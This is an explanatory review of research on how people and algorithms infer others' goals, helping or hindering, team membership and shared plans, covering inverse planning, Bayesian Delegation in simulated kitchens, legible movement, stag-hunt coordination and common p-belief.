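In this experiment, 20 adults watched a large and a small agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and, in half of the 24 scenarios, a boulder. The small agent could not push anything, and about 40% of its moves failed. Each scenario stopped at four points, which made 96 clips. After each clip, the participants said whether the large agent wanted the flower or the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small agent.

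In one scenario, the large agent passed over both objects, as if it might want either, and then stepped into the small agent's path. In another, it moved the boulder out of the way and later pushed the small agent onto the flower. The correlations with people's judgements were as follows:

| What the model had to predict | Inverse planning | Ten cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
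| "Wants the flower" | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| "Wants the tree" | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| "Helping" | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| "Hindering" | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Social goal or object goal | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Helping or hindering, among social goals | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All four goals, after the complete video | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The two models' overall scores are close, and the cue model did better on the flower and tree goals. It also matched the planning model in detecting that the large agent was interested in the small one, but it mostly failed to distinguish helping from hindering. In many clips where people were certain of the answer, it gave each a probability of about 50%. As with Tom's nudge, the movement alone doesn't show which was intended.

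The cue model also generalised poorly. After training on the scenarios without a moving boulder, its predictions correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements of the scenarios with one, and at 0.36 when the two sets were swapped. With so many adjustable weights, it had apparently fitted the particular mazes it was trained on. Ullman and colleagues also tuned the planning model somewhat, by choosing ranges for its reward settings that suited the clips.

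In one scene where the planning model's judgment differed from people's, the small agent was about to enter the room with the flower when the large agent came up from behind, pushed it one step further, and left for the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it wasn't, because the small agent was nearly there already and a sensible helper would have saved its energy. A crude rule that pushing someone towards their goal is helping would have matched people's judgment here. But people may care about the gesture as well as the difference it makes. Ullman and colleagues point out a related gap in their model. Its agents help only when the other agent has some chance of success, whereas people often help even when they think the other person will fail.

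### Could both accounts be right?

The cue account now has better models, including SocialGNN, a neural network that learns to label social scenes from visual information about the agents and objects in them. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with SIMPLE, an inverse planning model that includes a physics simulator. SIMPLE proposes goals, a relationship and a physical strength for each agent, simulates what would happen, and checks the result against the observed paths.

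For this comparison, 200 people judged 100 animations of two agents who could carry, block and pull things. SIMPLE's correlation with their judgements was 0.82 for the agents' goals and 0.78 for whether the agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial. The other models' correlations were all below 0.6. SIMPLE's advantage was greatest when the agents competed for one object. Two agents in a tug-of-war stay close and move together, which SocialGNN often classed as cooperation. SocialGNN identified none of the relationships in these scenes correctly, while SIMPLE identified 91%. SIMPLE identified fewer of the goals in these scenes than people did, 59% compared with 76%.

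The speed of people's judgments favours the cue account. SIMPLE needs many simulations for each clip, and Ying and colleagues accept that this is probably not how people instantly recognise a quarrel across the street. They suggest that a fast network could learn to reproduce the conclusions of slow inference. If the brain works in a similar way, the planning model describes what people conclude and the network describes how they do it so quickly, so the dispute is largely about which of the two a model is meant to explain.

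A brain-imaging study also suggests that people use both visual processing and reasoning about others' minds. In *Both visual and theory-of-mind computations explain unique variance in the social brain*, Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) scanned 25 people as they watched ten-second clips of social interactions. A visual network model and an inverse planning model each accounted for some brain activity that the other did not, both in regions that respond to the sight of social interaction and in regions associated with theory of mind. The visual model seemed to fit earlier activity and the planning model later activity, but this analysis was exploratory and comes from a conference poster.

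### Working out who is on whose team

Between two people there is one relationship to judge, but three people can group in five ways, since they may all work together, all work alone, or form any of three pairs that leaves one person out. A pair may also be cooperating in order to beat the third person.

In the model of Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, an observer treats each possible arrangement as a hypothesis. Two kinds of planning predict what people would do under it:

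- In joint planning, the members of a team act as if a single planner controlled all of them and maximised the sum of their rewards. Each member then carries out their own part of the plan.
- In best response, someone predicts what the people outside their team will do, treats those predictions as a fixed part of the surroundings, and does whatever is best for themselves given that.

Joint planning and best response can be combined, with the output of one feeding into the other. For example, Alice might predict that Bob and Carol will plan jointly against her, and choose her best response to their plan. Shum and colleagues call these structures Composable Team Hierarchies. The observer then judges how well each structure explains the actions she sees, as she does with individual goals.

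They tested the model with a stag hunt, a standard coordination game. Three hunters move around a grid with two hares and two stags. A hunter can catch a hare alone, which is worth 1 point. A stag is worth 20 points, split among the hunters who catch it, but at least two hunters have to enter its square at the same moment. Stags also run away, so a hunter usually has to cut them off. The game ends as soon as a hare or a stag is caught.

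For example, Alice might be next to a hare while Bob approaches a stag further off. If she is working alone, the hare is worth 1 to her and the stag almost nothing, because she can't catch it by herself. If she and Bob are a team, the stag is worth 20 to the pair. With β = 1, and ignoring discounting and the risk of failure, she would walk past the hare 27% of the time if working alone and almost always if working with Bob. An observer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would therefore be 79% sure that they were a team after seeing her take one step past the hare.

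The 37 participants often decided that quickly too. They watched nine scenes a few moves at a time and rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating, and the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with their average ratings. The model's estimates also reversed when theirs did. In one scene, a hunter who seemed to be helping to corner a stag turned aside for a hare at the last moment, and both the participants' ratings and the model's estimates then indicated that the pair was not cooperating. The participants' judgments were generally less confident than the model's, but in one scene they suspected cooperation sooner. Raising the model's starting probability of cooperation brought its estimates closer to their ratings in that scene, so people may expect cooperation by default.

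Participants also predicted each hunter's next move. The team model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74. For a model without joint planning, in which each hunter chooses the best response to others who think one step less far ahead, the correlation was only 0.38. This is good evidence that people expect teammates to act on a common plan rather than each respond individually to the others.

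These experiments give weaker evidence against the idea that people judge from movement cues. Hunters who want the same stag have to converge on it, so whether they are closing in on the same animal would probably predict many of the ratings, and Shum and colleagues did not test a cue model. They acknowledge the problem and propose new scenes in which teammates help from a distance, such as by opening doors for one another. The experiments also used only the simplest hierarchies, so they don't show that people keep track of alliances within alliances. In addition, the model's computation grows quickly with the size of the group, and the model doesn't represent punishment or dislike.

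### Consideration for someone who isn't there

In the mazes and the stag hunt, everyone affected is in view. But people also reveal how much they care about others who are out of view, for example when they take the last coffee pod or use parking space that two cars could have shared. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023) studied such choices in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* and argue that they can reveal more than open help. A bus passenger may offer someone a seat to look kind, but has less to gain by just leaving it free.

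In their experiments, a chooser took two snacks from a box and a colleague later got the rest. Their model gives the chooser this utility:

utility = w(self) × own reward + w(other) × the reward the chooser expects the other person to get

The second weight does the same job as a helper's ρ. The word "expects" matters, because the chooser may not know the colleague's tastes. If the box holds two brownies and two cupcakes and the chooser prefers brownies, what people conclude depends on what the chooser knows:

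| What the chooser knows | Takes both brownies | Takes one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the colleague's tastes | Cares mostly about themselves | Cares about the colleague |
| The colleague prefers cupcakes | Cares about both of them | Doesn't care about the colleague |

Leaving someone a choice looks considerate only if you don't know what they would choose. The model explains this by assuming that a second snack of the same kind is less enjoyable than the first. If the first is worth 1 on average and a second of the same kind is worth half as much, a colleague with unknown tastes can expect 2 from one of each and 1.5 from a matching pair. Without that assumption, both pairs would be worth 2, and an observer could infer nothing from which pair was left.

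Davis and colleagues ran four experiments with 40 people each. In the third, the chooser did not know which colleague would come next, so participants had to judge the chooser's general attitude towards other people. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for a version without the diminishing enjoyment. Two simpler rules did worse. Judging choosers by how much they gave up produced a correlation of 0.41, and judging them by how well the colleague did produced one of 0.35.

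The fourth experiment reversed the question. Participants knew how much the chooser cared about the colleague and had to infer what the chooser believed. When a considerate person kept both burgers and left two veggie wraps, participants concluded that she thought the colleague preferred wraps. When a selfish person did the same, they concluded that she probably didn't know what the colleague preferred. So an observer who already trusts someone can infer what that person believes from an apparently inconsiderate act, which is roughly what Luis failed to do when Dana kept searching.

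These choosers ranged from indifferent to kind, and none wanted the colleague to be worse off. The model did not include concern for reputation. Participants learned the chooser's tastes from a caption or a record of earlier purchases, which observers in an office rarely have.

### Kind acts with other explanations

A person can help someone without placing a positive weight on that person's reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that altruism and an agent's own rewards can produce the same behaviour. A hunter who joins a stag hunt gets 10 points instead of 1, so she has a reason to join even if she doesn't care about her partner. Similarly, Tom might nudge people because he enjoys it. Ullman's participants couldn't give that explanation because it wasn't among the four goals they could choose from.

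Cooperation can also rest on commitment. In *Inferring Joint Commitment from Observed Coordination*, 785 people across two experiments watched two farmers harvest berries and judged how committed the farmers were to each other. Participants judged them more committed when they needed each other to avoid a poor result, and when they had already coordinated successfully. Such partners may keep cooperating because each is counting on the other, whether or not they care about the other's harvest.

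The relationship between two people also matters. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, point out that co-workers can be strongly invested in each other's success and still be quite formal with each other. In their model, physically or emotionally exposing actions cause less discomfort as a relationship becomes more intimate, so two people who bite into the same burrito are probably close. An observer learns much less if it was the last burrito at a food truck, because sharing it may have been the only way for both of them to eat.

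## Choosing your own part of a task while inferring your partner's

A participant in a task has to act as well as judge, unlike someone who only watches two people share a burrito. Suppose Sam and Priya, who have just met, are making a salad, and Priya takes a step towards the tomato. Sam should probably take the lettuce, but Priya may be walking past the tomato to fetch a plate. Each is also watching the other to work out which part of the task to take.

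*Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for this problem, called Bayesian Delegation, and tests it in simulated kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*. Both cooks know the recipe, want to finish it as soon as possible, and can't talk. Sam therefore doesn't have to infer what Priya cares about, as Luis did with Dana, but only which part of the job she is doing now.

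### Who does what

The algorithm splits a recipe into sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato or putting it on a plate. An allocation says who is working on which sub-task. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four: Priya takes the tomato and Sam the lettuce, they do it the other way round, both work on the tomato, or both work on the lettuce. At every time step, each cook goes through the same procedure:

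1. List the possible allocations.
2. Give each a starting probability. An allocation gets zero if it includes a sub-task that nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole. The others get more if their sub-tasks are quick to finish.
3. Update these probabilities on everyone's visible actions, using inverse planning.
4. Pick the likeliest allocation and take your own part in it.
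5. Plan your next move, either around your partner or jointly with them.

The starting probabilities come from a simple formula:

P(allocation) ∝ sum of 1 / (cost of finishing the sub-task), over the sub-tasks in the allocation

Suppose the tomato and the lettuce would each take either cook 4 steps. An allocation that splits the work scores 1/4 + 1/4, and one in which both cooks share a sub-task scores 1/4, so each split starts with a probability of one third and each shared allocation with one sixth. Suppose also that the two items lie in opposite directions and that β = 1, so that a cook steps towards their allocated item 88% of the time, as in the narrow kitchen earlier.

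| Allocation | At the start | Priya steps towards the tomato while Sam ties his apron | Both step towards the tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya tomato, Sam lettuce | 33% | 59% | 17% |
| Priya lettuce, Sam tomato | 33% | 8% | 17% |
| Both tomato | 17% | 29% | 64% |
| Both lettuce | 17% | 4% | 1% |

While Sam is tying his apron, he gets his own job from Priya's step, because the likeliest allocation now gives him the lettuce. If they both set off for the tomato, they both conclude that they are sharing it. (The journal article says that β → ∞ means random behaviour. This is a slip for β → 0, which the preprint, *Too many cooks* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), has right.)

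Sam then uses either best response or joint planning, like the hunters in Shum and colleagues' model. If the allocation he has picked gives him and Priya different sub-tasks, he predicts the moves she would make if everyone else stood still and responds to those, which stops him from walking into her. If they share a sub-task, he carries out his half of a joint plan.

Joint planning can produce behaviour that nobody programmed. The cooks have no "pass" action, but if the tomatoes are on Priya's side of a counter and the only knife is on Sam's, the joint plan is for her to leave a tomato on the counter and for him to pick it up.

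The algorithm leaves out a real participant's knowledge of his own intentions. Sam updates only on what everyone can see, so he treats his own moves as evidence about his own job. If he meant to fetch the lettuce and stepped the wrong way, he would start to believe that his job was the tomato. The advantage is that both cooks work from the same evidence, so they tend to settle on the same allocation of jobs. They sometimes differ because each runs a separate approximate planner with some randomness in it.

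The probabilities also return to their starting values whenever a cook finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible. So even if Priya has chopped everything she could and avoided the plates, Sam can't conclude that she likes chopping. Bayesian Delegation models how someone works out what a partner is doing from moment to moment, but it doesn't represent the partner's lasting preferences.

### Cooks of the same type

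In the first test, every cook in a team ran the same algorithm. They had 100 time steps to prepare one of three dishes (a chopped tomato, a tomato and a lettuce on separate plates, or a salad on one plate) in one of three kitchens. In the open kitchen, the cooks could reach everything. The partly divided one made them use a narrow gap or pass things across a counter, and the fully divided one confined each of them to one half. Wu, Wang and colleagues ran each combination 20 times and compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler cooks:

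- The fixed-beliefs cook uses the same starting probabilities but never updates them.
- The uniform-priors cook updates, but starts with all allocations equally likely.
- The divide-and-conquer cook never considers sharing a sub-task.
- The greedy cook takes whichever sub-task it can finish soonest and ignores its partner.

A "shuffle" in the table is a move that undoes the one before, such as stepping left and then right, or picking up a plate and putting it back.

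| Type of cook | Steps, two cooks | Sub-tasks completed, two cooks | Shuffles, two cooks | Steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 |

The last two did poorly partly because of how the test was designed. In the fully divided kitchen, the cooks have to pass things to each other, and a cook who can't represent a shared sub-task can't plan to do that.

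The comparison with fixed beliefs isolates what a cook gains by watching its partner. With two cooks, watching saves 2.3 steps, about one standard error, while removing the sensible starting probabilities adds 15 steps. So for a pair of identical cooks, most of the coordination comes from both expecting the quick jobs to come first, and inference from each other's actions adds little on average. With three cooks, updating beliefs saves nearly 7 steps, about two and a half standard errors. The larger gain makes sense, since a larger team has more ways for two people to end up doing the same thing.

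The cases where updating matters most are also hard to see in the averages. Once both vegetables are chopped, the cooks can combine them and then plate the mixture, plate the tomato first, or plate the lettuce first. In the fully divided kitchen, neither cook can do everything, so they have to agree on an order. Cooks who don't learn may never agree on one. The fixed-beliefs and greedy cooks often got stuck with one holding a plate and the other holding lettuce, because neither put theirs down for the other to pick up. A cook using Bayesian Delegation can infer what its partner is trying to do and give way.

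### Mixed pairs

The second test is closer to ad hoc teamwork, because each cook worked with an unfamiliar partner of a different type. On average, a pair that included a Bayesian Delegation cook took 48.3 steps, compared with 48.8 for uniform priors, 50.0 for fixed beliefs, 62.5 for divide and conquer and 63.4 for greedy.

Bayesian Delegation took the fewest steps on average, and Wu, Wang and colleagues call it the best ad hoc collaborator of the five. But it beat uniform priors by only half a step, and each average has a standard error of about three quarters of a step. The gap between the three types of cook that can share a sub-task and the two that can't is much clearer.

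One cook can make up for another's weakness. Two greedy cooks took 71.1 steps, but a greedy cook with a Bayesian Delegation partner took 58.9. Two uniform-priors cooks took 50.4 steps. A uniform-priors cook took 36.6 with a Bayesian Delegation partner and almost as few, 38.0, with a fixed-beliefs partner, which learns nothing. One cook with sensible expectations seems to be enough, because the other can then follow its lead.

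All five types had the same list of sub-tasks, planner and goal of finishing quickly. A human stranger may divide the job up differently or have another dish in mind. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, adapted Bayesian Delegation for a robot that had to infer which of 30 dishes a person was making. They argue that the method works poorly when recipes share their early steps, because those steps fit many dishes and no dish gets a high probability.

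Unlike Sam, Ghose and colleagues' robot chooses actions that will make the person's next move informative. For example, stew and salad need many of the same vegetables, so the robot finishes gathering them but adds nothing to the pan or the bowl. The person then has to decide where the kale goes, which shows the robot which dish they are making. Ghose and colleagues report that this identified the dish earlier than Bayesian Delegation did, but their robot had a full list of possible dishes, and they assumed that the person never changed their mind.

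### Comparing the algorithm with people

The third test examined whether people infer allocations in the same way. Sixty people recruited online watched six scenes of two cooks at work, a few steps at a time, and each made 51 judgments. They used sliders to rate, for example, how likely it was that the blue cook was plating the tomato, that the red cook was, or that both were working on it together. According to the preprint's appendix, the analysis included the 45 people who answered the practice questions well enough.

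In one scene, the cook on the left moves to put a chopped tomato on the counter. He may be passing it to his partner for plating or freeing his hands to chop the lettuce. A few steps later, plating looks more likely, and both the participants' ratings and the algorithm's probabilities shift toward it.

The preprint gives these correlations with the participants' average judgments:

| Type of cook used as a model | Correlation |
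|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 0.78 |
| Uniform priors | 0.69 |
| Fixed beliefs | 0.69 |
| Divide and conquer | 0.56 |
| Greedy | 0.17 |

The starting probabilities and the updating seem to matter about equally here, since removing either one lowers the correlation by 0.09. The greedy model's low correlation is strong evidence that people don't explain each cook's behaviour separately. The researchers chose β = 1.3 because it fitted these same judgments, which will have made the fit look slightly better. In some scenes, the algorithm and people agreed on the most likely allocation, but the algorithm gave it a much higher probability.

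These participants watched the cooks but did not play, so the study tests inference, not adaptation. It shows that an observer's beliefs about who is doing what resemble the algorithm's, but not that a player would form the same beliefs or act on them. A player knows her own intentions, has to divide her attention between her partner and the cooking, and may find it easier to start on something and let her partner work around her. To test adaptation, researchers would have to let people play with a partner, vary what the partner visibly does, and check whether the players switch sub-tasks when the algorithm would.

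### Do partners make themselves easy to read?

Sam can learn from Priya's first step only if it fits one job better than another. Researchers call behaviour legible if someone watching can tell early on what it is for. The most legible behaviour isn't always the most efficient.

Suppose a nurse has to reach a room three steps ahead and two to the right, and another room is three steps ahead and two to the left. She can go ahead first or turn right first, and both routes take five steps. If she goes ahead, someone watching her can't tell which room she wants until she turns. If she steps right, an observer who uses the softmax rule with β = 1 is immediately 88% sure of her destination. Stepping right first makes her goal clear sooner without adding any steps, but she has to think of the person watching.

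*Reasoning about Human Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people do this. Each of the 45 participants played a worker who had to walk across a grid to a particular workstation. A software partner, the fetcher, had to bring the right tool for that station but didn't know which station it was. Whenever the worker moved off the shortest paths to a station, the fetcher cut that station's probability to a twentieth of its previous value and rescaled the rest. This is a rough form of inverse planning. In the narrow kitchen, the softmax rule would do the same with β at about 1.5. If no single move suited all the stations still in contention, the fetcher waited, so an ambiguous route could waste the team's time.

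The participants played 16 layouts. In 14 of them, one of the shortest paths was also the most legible, as it is for the nurse. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 15:

- The baseline group read only that they had to reach the station.
- The incentive group also read that the fetcher had to infer their goal from their actions, and that the top 10% of them would earn a bonus for using few steps.
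- The instruction group read all of this, and also that their main objective was to let the fetcher work out the goal in as few moves as possible.

Together they played the 14 simpler layouts 630 times:

| | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 151 (24%) | 389 (62%) |
| Longer path | 11 (2%) | 79 (13%) |

People took a shortest path in 86% of these runs but a legible one in only 26%, although a path that was both shortest and legible was always available. In the two remaining layouts, where the clearest route could be longer, they also tended to choose the short route over the clear one.

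The paper concludes that most people acted legibly as soon as possible, based on a chart of how many extra steps they took before their goal became clear. This doesn't fit the counts in the table, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. The comparison between the groups depends less on the cutoff for counting an action as legible. The incentive group was no more legible than the baseline group (p = 0.92), while the instruction group was more legible (p = 0.01). So people became more legible when told to, but not when told only that their partner had to guess, even with money at stake. With 15 people in each group and many runs from each person, this is suggestive evidence at best.

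All three groups took significantly longer paths than a perfect player, which is unsurprising because any human error counts against them. More surprisingly, people who had more guidance took less efficient routes. Perhaps some of them took detours they thought would be clearer, when a direct route would have been just as clear.

In *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the runs from all 16 layouts to measure how reliably people choose the best move. For each position on each grid, they calculated the share of moves that were optimal. The workers visited 399 positions. In about 60% of them, all or nearly all moves were optimal. In about 30%, the share was between a half and nine tenths, and in about 10% it was close to zero, mostly because a single person had wandered there and made a mistake.

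They then converted each share into a separate value of β, which they call λ. By their formula, a position where 90% of moves are optimal gets a β of about 9.4, and a position where 50% are optimal gets about 1.4. The models in the earlier sections used one β for a whole task. If reliability varies this much between positions, an observer with a single β will read too much into some moves and too little into others. But most of the extreme values come from positions with very few visits, and the analysis would count a deliberate detour to signal a goal as an error. It also uses the same 45 people as the first study, so it can't independently confirm that study's results.

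In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested whether it helps people to see what their partner has inferred about their goal. They used a version of the same task with a much larger sample of 279 people. Some could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and the rest never could. The three groups needed about the same number of steps (p = 0.97) and the same amount of time.

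The display did seem to change how people thought about the task. About half of those who could always see it described trying to influence the fetcher, for example by coaxing it towards the right toolbox. In the group without it, 36% said the fetcher's actions confused them. These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the written answers into themes and one of the researchers checked the results. The researchers suggest that reading the display in real time may have overloaded people at critical moments, although participants' own ratings of mental effort did not differ between groups. Another possibility is that people could already tell which stations a move ruled out, so the display added little new information.

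These results help explain why good starting probabilities mattered so much in the simulated kitchens. If real partners usually take a short route without considering how it looks, their first few moves will often fit several jobs. Until they change direction, a newcomer has to rely on what people generally do first.

### Adding a few words

Partners can also communicate in words. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single instruction adds to what people infer from actions in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. In their mazes, a human character wants one of four coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. A robot helps by fetching keys and opening doors, but can't pick up gems. At the start, the human may give the robot an instruction such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

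Their model adds one term to inverse planning:

P(goal | instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction | plan for that goal) × product of P(action | plan for that goal)

To calculate the new term, the model plans the best route to each gem and picks out the steps in which the robot helps, such as unlocking a door. The language model GPT-3 then estimates how likely someone who needed that help would be to make the human's request. In one maze, the human can reach the green gem alone, the red gem is nearer the red door, and the yellow and blue gems are nearer the blue door. A request to unlock the blue door therefore makes the yellow and blue gems likely goals and counts against the other two, even though nobody has moved yet and the request doesn't mention a gem.

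Each of 120 people judged ten of 20 animated scenes, and half of the people saw the instructions. The model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. A version that ignored the instructions had a correlation of only 0.87 with the people who had seen them, so those people were using the words as well as the movements.

| Average probability that people gave the true goal | At the start | Halfway | At the end |
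|---|---|---|---|
| With an instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Without one | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

With four gems, guessing would give 0.25. A one-sentence instruction roughly doubled that before anybody moved, and people who saw only the actions hadn't caught up by the halfway point. By the end, the instruction made almost no difference. It rarely identified the gem by itself, so people still needed the later moves to choose among the remaining gems. People who saw the instructions also agreed with one another more.

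The researchers wrote the instructions, and each one matched what the characters then did. Real speakers forget to mention a key, or ask for one door and then think of a better route. The model can't account for this because it assumes that people describe parts of the best plan. Its inferences also easily go wrong when the human character stands idle for a few steps. The participants, like the people who rated the cooks, were observers, so the study doesn't show how well someone in the robot's position would use the same instructions.

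The model also simplifies the robot's position by treating the human and the robot as a single mind with one goal and one plan. This would leave the human with no reason to speak, since the robot would already know the plan. Ying and colleagues accept this oddity because modeling two separate minds is much harder. An observer would have to track what the robot believes about the human's goal, and how the human chooses her words based on what she thinks the robot believes.

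## When your partner is also trying to work out what you will do

Real partners each try to predict someone who is trying to predict them. Treating the two as a single mind hides this problem.

Suppose Nadia and Omar are on a stag hunt in the same valley, out of earshot. A stag is worth 20 to each of them, but only if both go after it. Either of them can catch a rabbit alone, and it is worth 10. If Nadia thinks Omar will go for the stag with probability p, the stag is worth 20 × p to her on average, and the rabbit is worth 10 for certain. She should go for the stag only if p is above one half.

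Omar has to make the same calculation about Nadia. Whether he hunts the stag depends on how likely he thinks she is to hunt it, which depends on how likely she thinks he is to hunt it, and so on without end. "Both hunt the stag" and "both hunt rabbits" are each a Nash equilibrium, so Nadia can't tell from the equilibria alone which to expect. Thinking harder doesn't settle it, because every further step raises the same question. Yet people do coordinate, so they must somehow stop this reasoning at some point.

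### Stopping after a few steps

One way to predict a partner who is also predicting you is to think only a fixed number of steps ahead. A level-0 player follows some simple habit without considering the partner. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on up to some level k. In *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021) describe players as starting from a stereotype of each other and building more sophisticated strategies from it.

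The result depends heavily on the stereotype. Suppose a level-0 Omar goes for the stag 60% of the time. The stag is then worth 12 to a level-1 Nadia and the rabbit 10, so under the softmax rule with β = 1 she goes for the stag 88% of the time. A level-2 Omar who responds to her almost always goes for the stag. But if the level-0 Omar goes for the stag only 40% of the time, the level-1 Nadia does so 12% of the time and the level-2 Omar almost never does. A small difference in what people expect of a level-0 partner leads to opposite and nearly certain choices two levels up, and the theory of levels doesn't explain where that expectation comes from.

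Ferreira and colleagues combined levels of reasoning with known human biases about risk in a mathematical model, without human data, and concluded that both can make coordination more common. In their game, a stag is worth 5, a hare is worth 1, and a failed stag hunt is worth −1, so hunting stag is the better choice if a hunter is more than one-third sure that the partner will do the same. For the one-shot game, they measure coordination by the mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare. They treat a bias that raises this probability as helping coordination. But this probability is also how confident a hunter must be before the stag is worth trying, so raising it could equally make hunters more reluctant.

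### Believing that you both believe

The regress can also end if both hunters are sure of the same thing and know that they both are. People have common knowledge of a fact if they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on forever. Messages are a surprisingly poor way to create common knowledge.

Suppose Nadia spots a stag and her phone texts Omar. Each phone automatically confirms every message it receives, and each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Nadia's phone has received no confirmation of its latest message. Either the message never reached Omar (probability 0.10), or it did and his confirmation got lost (0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09). The probability that he didn't get it is therefore 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%.

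If Omar has heard nothing, he has no reason to expect a stag and will go for a rabbit. So if Nadia has had no confirmation, there is at most a 47% chance that he is coming, and she should take a rabbit too. If Omar has received one message and nothing since, he should be 53% sure that Nadia is still waiting for her first confirmation, in which case she will take a rabbit, and so should he. The same argument applies however many messages get through. Two perfectly logical hunters would still go after rabbits after ten confirmations, although real hunters would presumably have gone for the stag long before that.

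Now suppose that a horn sounds whenever there is a stag in the valley, and each hunter has a 90% chance of hearing it. Anyone who hears it knows about the stag and is 90% sure that the other hunter heard it too. That is enough to go on, and the reason is a weaker version of common knowledge called common p-belief. There is common p-belief in a fact if something has happened that meets two conditions:

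- whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened;
- whenever it happens, everyone also believes the fact with probability at least p.

"Both hunters heard the horn" meets both conditions for p = 0.9. Monderer and Samet proved in 1989 that this definition is equivalent to the infinite list, in which everyone believes the fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. So a hunter who recognises an event that meets both conditions doesn't have to work through the layers. With the phones, common p-belief never gets above 47%, but these hunters need more than 50%.

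Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, wrote an algorithm that computes common p-belief exactly, and used it to explain choices from earlier experiments by Thomas and colleagues (2014). Those experiments had shown that people try to coordinate more often when they can infer common knowledge. Krafft and colleagues compared four models of a player who can choose between a safe action and a risky joint one:

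- The first takes the risk only if common p-belief is above the threshold that the payoffs set, which is one half for Nadia and Omar.
- The second takes the risk with a probability equal to the common p-belief, so a hunter who heard the horn would go for the stag 90% of the time.
- The other two use a fixed number of reasoning levels, one always choosing the best action and the other choosing in proportion to its beliefs.

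The second model explained people's decisions best, which suggests that people treat common belief as a matter of degree rather than just checking whether there is enough of it. Choosing in proportion to one's beliefs earns less than always taking the better option, but people do it in many other kinds of decision. This evidence comes from one set of experiments with a simple game, and Krafft and colleagues had to make assumptions about what each participant had observed and inferred.

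*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) also suggests that people use public events as a shortcut. In two studies, participants inferred that an event everyone had witnessed justified mutual understanding to any depth. De Freitas and colleagues propose that people track a few layers of who knows what and otherwise rely on whether something happened in public. Participants sometimes assumed more shared knowledge than there was or mixed up who knew what. Someone who relies on the horn can make the same kind of mistake if the other hunter was standing beside a waterfall and didn't hear it.

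### Acting on the deal you would have made

From the horn, Nadia and Omar learn that there is a stag and that they both know it, but they still have to pick one of the two equilibria. Misyak and colleagues proposed in 2014 that people ask themselves what they would agree to do if they could talk, and then do it, which is called virtual bargaining. Nadia and Omar would obviously agree to hunt the stag. If both think this way, each can hunt it without first predicting what the other predicts.

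It is harder when several deals are equally good. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in dynamic interactions by converging on tacitly agreed joint plans*, studied this with a game in which two strangers each decide, at the same moment and without communicating, whether to press a button. These are the points in the simpler of their two experiments:

| | Partner presses | Partner doesn't press |
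|---|---|---|
| You press | −1 each | 7 for you, 3 for your partner |
| You don't press | 3 for you, 7 for your partner | 1 each |

Both players gain if exactly one of them presses, but each would rather be the one who does. They play 30 rounds, and a coloured die is rolled before each round. If one player is red and the other blue, they could tacitly agree to each press when their own colour comes up. They could just as well each press on the other's colour, or ignore the die and take turns.

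In the model, a player watches which of these deals the partner seems to be following:

appeal of pressing = −w(turns) × count(odd or even round) − w(colours) × count(colour of the die)

Each count goes up by 1 when the partner presses on that kind of round and down by 1 when the partner doesn't. The two weights differ from person to person. The softmax rule turns the appeal into a probability. For example, if your partner has pressed on all three blue rounds, and you attend only to colour, with a weight of 1, you will press on the next blue round 5% of the time.

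The researchers analysed 118 people in the first experiment and 126 in the second. The model predicted 67.0% of choices correctly in the first and 73.6% in the second. The next best model, which learns only whether pressing has been rewarding in general, predicted 61.5% and 59.7%. In the first experiment, the proportion of pairs in which exactly one person pressed rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last. In the second, 29 pairs settled into clearly matching strategies. Nine used the colours, nine took turns, and in the remaining eleven, one player always pressed and the other never did.

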